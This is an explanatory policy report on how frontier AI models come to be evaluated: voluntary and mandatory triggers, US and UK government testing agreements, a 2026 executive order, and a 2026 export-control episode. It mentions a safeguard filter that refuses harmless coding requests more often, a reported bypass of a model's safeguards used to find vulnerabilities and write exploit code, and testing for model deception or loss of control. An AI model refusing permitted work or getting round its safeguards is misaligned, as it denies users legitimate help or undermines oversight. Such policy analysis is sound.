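# Mandatory and voluntary triggers for evaluating frontier AI models

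## What an evaluation trigger is

An evaluation trigger is a rule that determines which artificial intelligence models or developers must or may undergo an evaluation, and when. Most triggers concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because governments worry that these systems could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape human control. A voluntary trigger takes effect only if the developer agrees, and the law does not penalize declining. A mandatory trigger takes effect by law as soon as a model or company meets its condition.

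Suppose a company called Tern Labs is training a model, Tern-3, in a country with this rule: anyone who uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model must give the national testing institute access to it 30 days before public release. The institute measures how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, and the developer then publishes a summary of the findings. The rule's drafters had to make five separate choices.

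### The five choices

The rule covers anyone who trains a model using more than a certain amount of compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. It could instead have covered companies above a certain level of revenue. Tern would then be exempt if it is a start-up with rich backers and no sales, even though its model would be the same.

Something must also trigger the evaluation. For Tern, the trigger is a planned public release, and a company can stay covered for years without planning one. If Tern keeps Tern-3 in-house and uses it to write the code for Tern-4, the 30-day period never starts. Other rules require an evaluation when a model reaches a capability threshold (a measured level of ability at which a duty starts), after an incident, or on a regular schedule.

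The drafters also had to decide what the evaluator examines. The institute that evaluates Tern's models looks at cyberattacks, so it would not flag a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at virology. They chose a public institute as the evaluator, though they could have accepted Tern's own staff or a private firm that Tern pays.

The last element of a trigger is the consequence. Tern only has to publish a summary, so it may release the model on day 31 even if the model emptied a simulated bank during the institute's test. A clause forbidding release until the institute approves would make the same test a release gate.

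For a company that wants to use its model privately first, the word "public" in this rule matters more than the compute figure.

### The stages of a model's life

A model can be tested at several stages, starting with training. The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model within the company, which can begin well before any outsider sees it. The developer may then release the model to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos's reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities alarmed the White House. The last stages are public release and the updates that follow it.

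Developers' own safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and how it responds to them, usually spread evaluations across these stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as typical. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, goes further and suggests testing when a model passes the previous state of the art, when the developer adds something substantial such as web search or a fine-tuning service, and when outsiders find new ways to draw more ability out of an unchanged model. The last case is awkward to write into a rule. Tern could leave Tern-3 untouched for a year while strangers publish software that makes it much better at hacking, and a trigger tied to Tern's own updates would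 not require a new test.

### Who does the evaluating

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings.

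Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Before the change, it described a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work. A large jump in capability leads to several weeks of expert probing, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps human volunteers. The evaluation therefore contains a small trigger system of its own. Testing a model through all three tiers in sequence could easily take all of Tern's 30 days.

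The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and can designate a model for the strictest duties even if it falls below the Act's compute threshold. Private evaluators do much of the remaining work. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on their own over long tasks, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or users. Neither has a legal right to access models, so they can test only what a developer allows, unless a law requires the developer to give outside evaluators access.

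### From open invitation to release gate

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are the two ends of a scale, and much current practice falls between them. One way to order the steps is by how serious the consequences would be for Tern if it refused.

1. An open invitation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a framework under which developers may give the US government early access to a model, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing, as the trade outlet MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Tern can ignore it.
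2. A public pledge, such as the White House commitments of 2023. Breaking one is embarrassing.
3. An agreement that the developer can leave, such as those under which CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
4. A voluntary review with rewards or threats attached. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's SI Force (for "Super Intelligence") has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline comes from the executive branch, which in June had used an export-control directive to cut off non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models.
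5. A legal duty to self-evaluate and publish, as in California's SB 53.
6. A legal duty to admit an outside evaluator, as in Illinois's SB 315.
7. A release gate. The American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days with a model, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk notes an exception that lets the developer go ahead if the government misses its own deadline.

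The scale measures compulsion, not how much outside testing takes place. By May 2026, NIST had counted more than 40 completed CAISI evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A developer can meet a duty of the fifth kind without showing its model to anyone outside the company.

### The first triggers, 2023 and 2024

The earliest triggers were pledges. In July 2023, seven companies promised internal and external red-teaming, meaning tests in which people attack a model to find its flaws. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promise to major public releases of models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others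 as examples of that frontier.

That line can be read in two ways. If the frontier meant the models of July 2023, the pledge would cover more and more of the market as other companies overtook GPT-4. If the frontier moved with the industry, the pledge would cover only a model that beat all existing ones. A second round in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best. If Tern had joined, and Tern-3 had beaten Tern-2 but fallen short of GPT-4, only the September wording would have covered it. Neither round named an outside tester or set a date for the tests. The July text presents the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

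In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union recognised an "increasing role" for governments in seeing that external evaluations take place, before and after deployment. Leading developers joined the statement, and Britain launched its testing institute. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving judgements about safety solely to the companies. This was a real change of principle but a weak trigger, since the statement did not oblige any company to hand over any model at any particular time.

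The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced something closer to a rule. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to assess risks across a model's life, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would write its own thresholds, though, and put them in its own safety framework. The commitments on outside testing are weaker. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, says companies should consider results from independent evaluators and home governments "as appropriate", and explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part.

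The only mandatory trigger in the United States in this period came from Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these mainly by capability, as large general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty depended on training compute, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models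 trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Covered companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of their red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance on how to run those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on weapons, hacking and a few other dangers. On a plain reading, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

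President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but CSIS finds that most US state bills still use its compute threshold as their reference point.

### Self-evaluation and outside evaluation

Executive Order 14110 legally required developers to report self-evaluations, which are tests they run on their own models, but it did not send outside testers to any company. Requiring outside evaluation, by a government body or an independent third party, is a separate choice that legislators have often declined to make. CSIS reports that the EU AI Act requires model evaluation but lets the provider do it internally, while California's SB 53 asks developers only to disclose whether they used a third party. A headline about "mandatory AI testing" may therefore describe a law under which a developer tests its own model and files the results.

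The case for having outsiders test frontier models is mostly about incentives. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on AI accountability, one respondent argued that companies have little reason to commission external audits unless the law or their customers demand them. OpenAI argued instead that voluntary commitments should suffice for pre-deployment testing. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) favoured requiring independent evaluations "where warranted", and set out the two main objections, cost and a lack of agreed standards.

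The cost objection is weak for frontier developers. The US Chamber of Commerce put an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which could hurt a small business but is little for a company spending $100 million on a training run. The objection about standards is stronger. The AI Security Institute itself judged the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and saw their value in checking companies' claims and giving governments early warning. If that judgement still holds, it is a much stronger argument against release gates, which need a defined passing standard, than against requiring companies to let outsiders examine their models.

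### Model tests and compliance audits

An outside evaluator may still not test the model itself. A model test examines what a model can do or tends to do. A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows the law or its own safety framework, and an auditor can do most of that with documents and interviews. Tern could pass an audit in the same month that Tern-3 became able to write working exploits, if Tern had not committed in its framework to checking for that ability. It could also fail an audit because of missing paperwork on a harmless model.

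Evaluation and auditing are easily confused in discussion. CSIS, describing one disputed clause in the California bill, writes of a "third-party evaluator" in one sentence and "third-party auditing" in the next. Anyone who reads that a law requires developers to bring in a third party has to check whether the requirement is for an evaluation or an audit.

An audit against a company's own framework also depends on how specific the framework's commitments are. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks twelve developers published after Seoul, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. If Tern has promised to seek external testing "where appropriate", an auditor who finds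 that it sought none will struggle to call that a breach.

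## Relying on developers to volunteer their models

If no law makes Tern Labs admit an outside evaluator, Tern's managers decide whether anyone else tests Tern-3 before its release. They might agree because a government team may find a flaw that Tern's own staff missed, and because officials and large customers tend to view a cooperative company favorably. But they might also refuse, since testing can delay a launch, and if the result is alarming, Tern could lose a contract and have to rebuild safeguards and answer awkward questions from Congress.

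### The developer's choice

These reasons fit into a short inequality. Let B be the benefit to Tern of submitting the model, C the cost of the delay, p the chance that the evaluator makes a damaging finding, and L what such a finding would cost Tern. Tern submits the model if

B > C + p × L

In an invented example, B = 20, C = 5 and L = 50, in millions of dollars. If Tern-3 has a 5 percent chance of a damaging finding, the expected cost of submitting it is 5 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.5, well below B, so Tern submits it. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected cost is 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 30, and Tern does not submit it. The expected cost equals B when the chance is 30 percent. An office that tests only the models developers volunteer would see those below 30 percent and none above it, and it could collect many reassuring results while missing the models that most need testing.

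A penalty for refusing changes the second decision if the expected penalty is above 10, because Tern saves 10 by holding back the riskier model. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that Tern has to pay it. If the chance of enforcement is one in four, a fine of 50 makes submitting the model cheaper, since the expected penalty is 12.5. A fine of 30 is too small, since it gives an expected penalty of 7.5.

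Measures other than penalties could also lead developers to volunteer their models. Tern would volunteer the riskier model if L fell below 30, which is the economic argument for keeping test results confidential. It would also volunteer if B rose above 30, perhaps because submitting the model made Tern eligible for government contracts. Faster testing alone would not be enough, because even if the delay cost nothing, the expected loss of 25 would still exceed the benefit of 20.

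The inequality assumes that Tern has a fair idea of p. This is often realistic because developers run their own tests first, but a company without a virologist may be guessing about virology. The inequality also leaves out what happens later to a dangerous model that no outsider has tested. Suppose that a damaging flaw in the riskier model has an even chance of coming to light after release and costing Tern 80, and that an early test would have let Tern fix it. Holding back then carries an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 20. This is more than the 10 Tern loses by submitting, so it submits even without a legal penalty for holding back. How well voluntary testing works therefore depends partly on how likely the public is to discover a problem and blame the developer for it.

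### Whether silence exposes a refusal

Economists have a more optimistic answer to the problem of developers holding back models. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it if they choose. Buyers take silence as a bad sign, which pushes nearly every seller to disclose.

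Suppose four developers have models that score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test, and each can publish its score or keep quiet. If all four kept quiet, customers would assume each model scored the average, 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then know that the other two models average 40, so the developer with 50 publishes as well, and customers can work out that the last model scored 30. If developers' decisions about government testing followed this pattern, a government could make the test voluntary and let customers draw their own conclusions about any company that declined.

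The argument fails when outsiders do not know whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye (1985) made this point about company managers and investors in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In the same example, with four equally likely scores, half of all developers might have no score because nobody ever tested their model. A customer cannot tell them from developers hiding a low score, so the customer expects a silent developer's model to score about 53, the average over both groups. Developers with 30 or 50 keep quiet because their scores are below that average, and only those with 70 or 90 publish.

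In *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon showed that firms withhold less information as outsiders become more certain that the firms have it. If only a tenth of the developers in the example lacked a score, the developer with 50 would go back to publishing its score, and only the developer with 30 would withhold one. People may also be less suspicious of withheld information than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran laboratory games in which one player could reveal or withhold a number. When that player withheld it, the other players guessed too high.

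Anyone designing a voluntary trigger should publish who took part. Otherwise, when a developer says nothing about Tern-3, customers can't tell whether the developer passed a confidential test, was never invited, or refused an invitation.

### The testing agreements

The first American testing agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk notes that the institute that later became CAISI announced them in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they provided access to each company's major new models before and after public release, but they did not provide for telling the public about the testing and left out other frontier developers. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and that month it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and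 xAI.

CAISI tests for cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* also lists AI agents whose behaviour could be difficult to control at scale. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and NIST says they give regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI cannot compel companies to submit their models. As The Next Web points out, a company that found a dangerous capability in its own model could lawfully decline the test and release the model anyway.

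NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations shows that developers do volunteer models, but the agreements' coverage of the frontier is harder to judge. NIST's announcement counts evaluations before and after release together, and does not break the total down by company or result. A count of submitted models also cannot show how many models developers withheld. In the invented example, an office could complete 40 tests without testing any model with p above 0.3.

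Herald Business, relaying a New York Times report, names Meta as the one major US developer that had not joined, although Tom's Hardware took the five companies that had to be every major American frontier lab. Officials were exchanging confidential emails with Meta and pressing it to sign. As Grossman and Milgrom's work would predict, Meta's absence was informative once five rivals had publicly agreed. But the public learned of the dispute from anonymous sources, and a smaller company that declined would attract much less attention.

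The agreements have become less visible since then. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department took down the web section describing the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements, without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI kept testing, and appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government's export controls took it offline in June, though Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on that decision. CAISI still depends on developers to volunteer their models, and other government officials don't have to act on its findings.

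The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on developers' consent. It tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they behave when acting on their own, and how well their safeguards hold up. It found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Transformer also compared what developers published about outside testing. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI, which has almost six times CAISI's funding, gets more out of its access, although developers may be unable to publish anything CAISI found in classified work.

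UK AISI's access also proved fragile. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the institute would not be able to test new models from either company. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The White House had reportedly asked the labs to hold back their newer models. If so, the developers may not have changed their view of British testing. A foreign evaluator that relies on consent needs the goodwill of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's home government. Washington's displeasure adds to the right-hand side of the inequality, and Britain can do little to reduce it.

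### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The Trump administration's voluntary trigger comes from an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a test and a way for developers to volunteer for it.

A classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The definition does not consider biological or chemical weapons, so it excludes a model with advanced virology skills but weak hacking skills. The order gives CAISI no role by name. The Commerce Department takes part through the director of NIST, one of several officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

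The order then describes a framework under which a developer may do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

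Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "trusted partners", the first outside partners to receive it, which can be months before public release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* both describe the 30 days as coming before public release. A review on that schedule would have missed the limited release of Mythos in April, which the order's wording would have covered. The words "up to" also make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that allowed two days of access would still be within the framework as the order describes it.

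The trigger is also somewhat circular. The government has to run its benchmark on a model to find out whether the model is covered, but before release it can do so only if the developer provides the model. Tern could therefore avoid a determination before release by withholding its model. The Congressional Research Service says the order could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

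Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but the order does not ban compulsion altogether. It preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and Congress can still legislate. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

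The order gives developers little legal protection in return. It creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so if officials leaked details of Tern-3, Tern would have to rely on its own agreement with the government or on another law. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their training data, model design and red-team results, and that sensitive model details stored by the government would be a tempting target for hackers.

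### A framework in confidence

The White House met its deadline for the AI framework but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said on August 3 that the framework was complete. Almost everything else known about it comes from people who attended meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models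 as close to public release as possible, which seems inconsistent with an order that starts counting from release to the first partners.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reports that the White House circulated a draft of the rules, companies sent back edits, and the White House presented the final version at a meeting in early August. It did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory. They were still unsure how to contact the government, who would review a model and which models counted. One source said the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. A company that wants to cooperate can work with that definition, but one that would rather not submit a particular model can decide that it does not qualify, and nobody can show that the company is wrong.

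Attendance at the meetings is the best public evidence of which companies may take part, but it is weak evidence because going to a briefing does not commit a company to submitting a model. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended on August 4. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, adds that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed the draft by late July.

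Outsiders depend on companies to disclose which models they have submitted. CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that his company had put GPT-6 Astra through the review before release, although it did not have to, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Google said on July 21, before the White House had finished the framework, that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

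This is close to the situation in Dye's model. OpenAI had a submission it was happy to announce, and did so. A rival that says nothing could have submitted its model without announcing it, judged the model to be outside the vague definition, or refused to submit it.

Secrecy helps in two ways. A published benchmark could show attackers which capabilities worry the NSA, and confidential results reduce the loss L that deters developers. But the White House could keep the results secret and still publish the rules and a list of participants. Participants would keep most of the protection, and it would be easier to notice which companies stayed away. Instead, the White House kept everything confidential, which also shut out companies that might have volunteered. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy that officials had briefed only a handful of firms. Americans for Responsible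 Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only tech companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had the opposite concern, that the secrecy was a step towards de facto licensing.

The framework has little to offer developers who do not care about the US government's opinion of them. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not want this. For a Chinese developer, B in the inequality is close to zero.

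### Kept and broken commitments

Voluntary promises to test and to publish predate the 2026 framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025), is the most systematic check on them. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score the public record of 16 companies that had signed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could credit only what a company had made public, so a firm with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored zero. The scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot verify the promises than that companies broke them.

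The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had independent reviewers grade seven leading developers for the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The institute's views may have influenced the grades, but it is fairly easy to check whether a company has reported such tests.

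When a pledge covers "major" releases or "frontier" models, the developer interprets those words and can easily decide that a model falls outside them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025), and it published a short report about three weeks after the launch. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Neither company disowned its pledge, but each decided that the pledge did not apply to the model in question.

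Meta's report on Muse Spark is a milder case. Meta launched the model on April 8, 2026 and said it had evaluated it extensively beforehand under its updated safety framework (Fortune, 2026). The detailed safety report is dated April 28 (Meta, 2026). An earlier version may have existed, and nothing suggests that Meta skipped the tests. But if the April 28 version was the first, outsiders could not check Meta's conclusion that the remaining risks were acceptable until the model had been in public use for 20 days.

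Developers can also rewrite a commitment. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. In February 2026 it replaced its safety framework with a version that dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

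Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the frontier may move to companies that take less care. The same problem weakens voluntary rules in general. Keeping a promise puts a developer at a greater disadvantage as competition gets fiercer, so the developer is most likely to drop it when rivals are rushing to release powerful models, which is also when outside testing would be most useful. A law can bind the rivals too, at least those within its jurisdiction.

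The signatories of the September 2026 White House accord have added promises to bring in outside auditors, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal mechanism for enforcing them.

Most of the clear cases of broken promises involve reports that came late or never appeared, but a company can test a model properly and still fail to write up the results. Pledges have led to practices that hardly existed before 2023, such as published safety frameworks and government testing of unreleased models. They have worked less well as triggers for evaluation, because the company that made the pledge interprets the trigger, decides whether a model has met it, and can change it.

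### The case for asking

Voluntary testing has been quick to set up. CAISI's predecessor had agreements with two leading developers within about a year of its creation, and the White House produced its framework in 60 days. Congress has moved far more slowly. Altman told Axios, as reported by NDTV Profit, that he had expected lawmakers to create a basic framework after he testified in 2023, and that they still had not, partly because the technology changes so fast. Voluntary agreements can change as quickly as the technology does, since evaluators who discover that they should be testing for something new can ask for it the next month.

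Developers who volunteer their models may also give evaluators deeper access. For example, developers give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards, which evaluators need to find out what a model could do for someone who had broken its safeguards. A statute could require the same access, but a company under compulsion has reason to hand over only what the statute lists and to have its lawyers review every answer. A company that has invited the evaluators can let its engineers mention what worries them. This argument is plausible and has some support in practice, but no study has measured how much a legal duty would reduce candour. Companies under a legal duty can also volunteer more than the law requires.

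In the United States, the strongest argument for asking developers to volunteer their models is that a president can do so without Congress. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), published a month before the executive order, examines the laws a president might use to force developers to submit models. The most promising was the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used for his reporting rule. Title I lets the president make companies prioritise defence contracts. Title III funds the production of critical goods. Title VII lets the government gather information from industry, usually by inspecting books and premises to find weak points in supply chains. The paper concludes that none of these titles comfortably covers forcing a company to hand over an AI model. If this is right, a president who imposed a mandatory trigger without Congress could face years of litigation,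 while a voluntary one could start the following week.

Their proposal used existing powers. Developers would let CAISI test models with new capabilities for two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that a model would expose hospitals, election offices or power companies to attack, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's director would then judge whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could draw on an existing emergency fund to help the likely targets find weaknesses in their systems and protect their networks. The test would help the public even if the developer released the model on schedule, because defenders could start preparing before the release.

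Ball and Frazier thought developers would agree because they would fear the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". In the inequality, this headline is the expected penalty that makes Tern submit its riskier model. They also hoped that cooperation would prevent a mandatory regime. The Next Web doubts that the threat of such a regime has much influence under an administration that prefers light regulation.

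Journalists can report that a lab bypassed the test only if they find out that it did. Ball and Frazier envisioned objective, publicly disclosed evaluations by CAISI. The administration instead chose a classified benchmark and a confidential framework, and nobody is required to disclose which models went through it. A developer that quietly skips the review today has little to fear from the press unless someone leaks the fact, and most of the remaining pressure to take part comes from the government itself.

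## When voluntary review is backed by government pressure

The government can put heavy pressure on a developer even without a law requiring testing. In June 2026, just after Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department used the export controls it administers against a model that Anthropic had already launched. Under these controls, a company may need a licence before it supplies sensitive technology to foreigners.

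### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters against hacking and sensitive biology requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

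According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private evaluators and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

On June 12 at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone.

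The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the controls kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials have described their assessment only in general terms.

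According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem, after which the government would lift the control and Fable 5 would return to general release. The control amounts to a release gate, although the government imposed it three days after the release.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter left Fable 5 under export controls. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

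By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is unclear which technical standard those safeguards failed.

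The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic lists four:

1. to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release;
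2. to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the new safeguards;
3. to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
4. to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first item is a capability-based evaluation trigger agreed between one company and the government. Anthropic describes the list as partly a continuation of earlier work, so not all of it can be attributed to the controls. The list also includes no penalty for breaking a commitment and no test for what counts as a material advance.

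### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 and showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. At their request, it launched the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

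A source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it was becoming stricter in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, objected that the term "Mythos-like" was unclear. A model might reproduce one of Mythos's findings without being able to do what made Mythos unusual.

OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether officials chose the partners or only saw the list. OpenAI wanted to offer the model to everyone on June 26 but waited 13 days, although no public order or licence requirement forced it to. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is very likely, but nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI would have refused the same request in May.

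### The "is informed" letter

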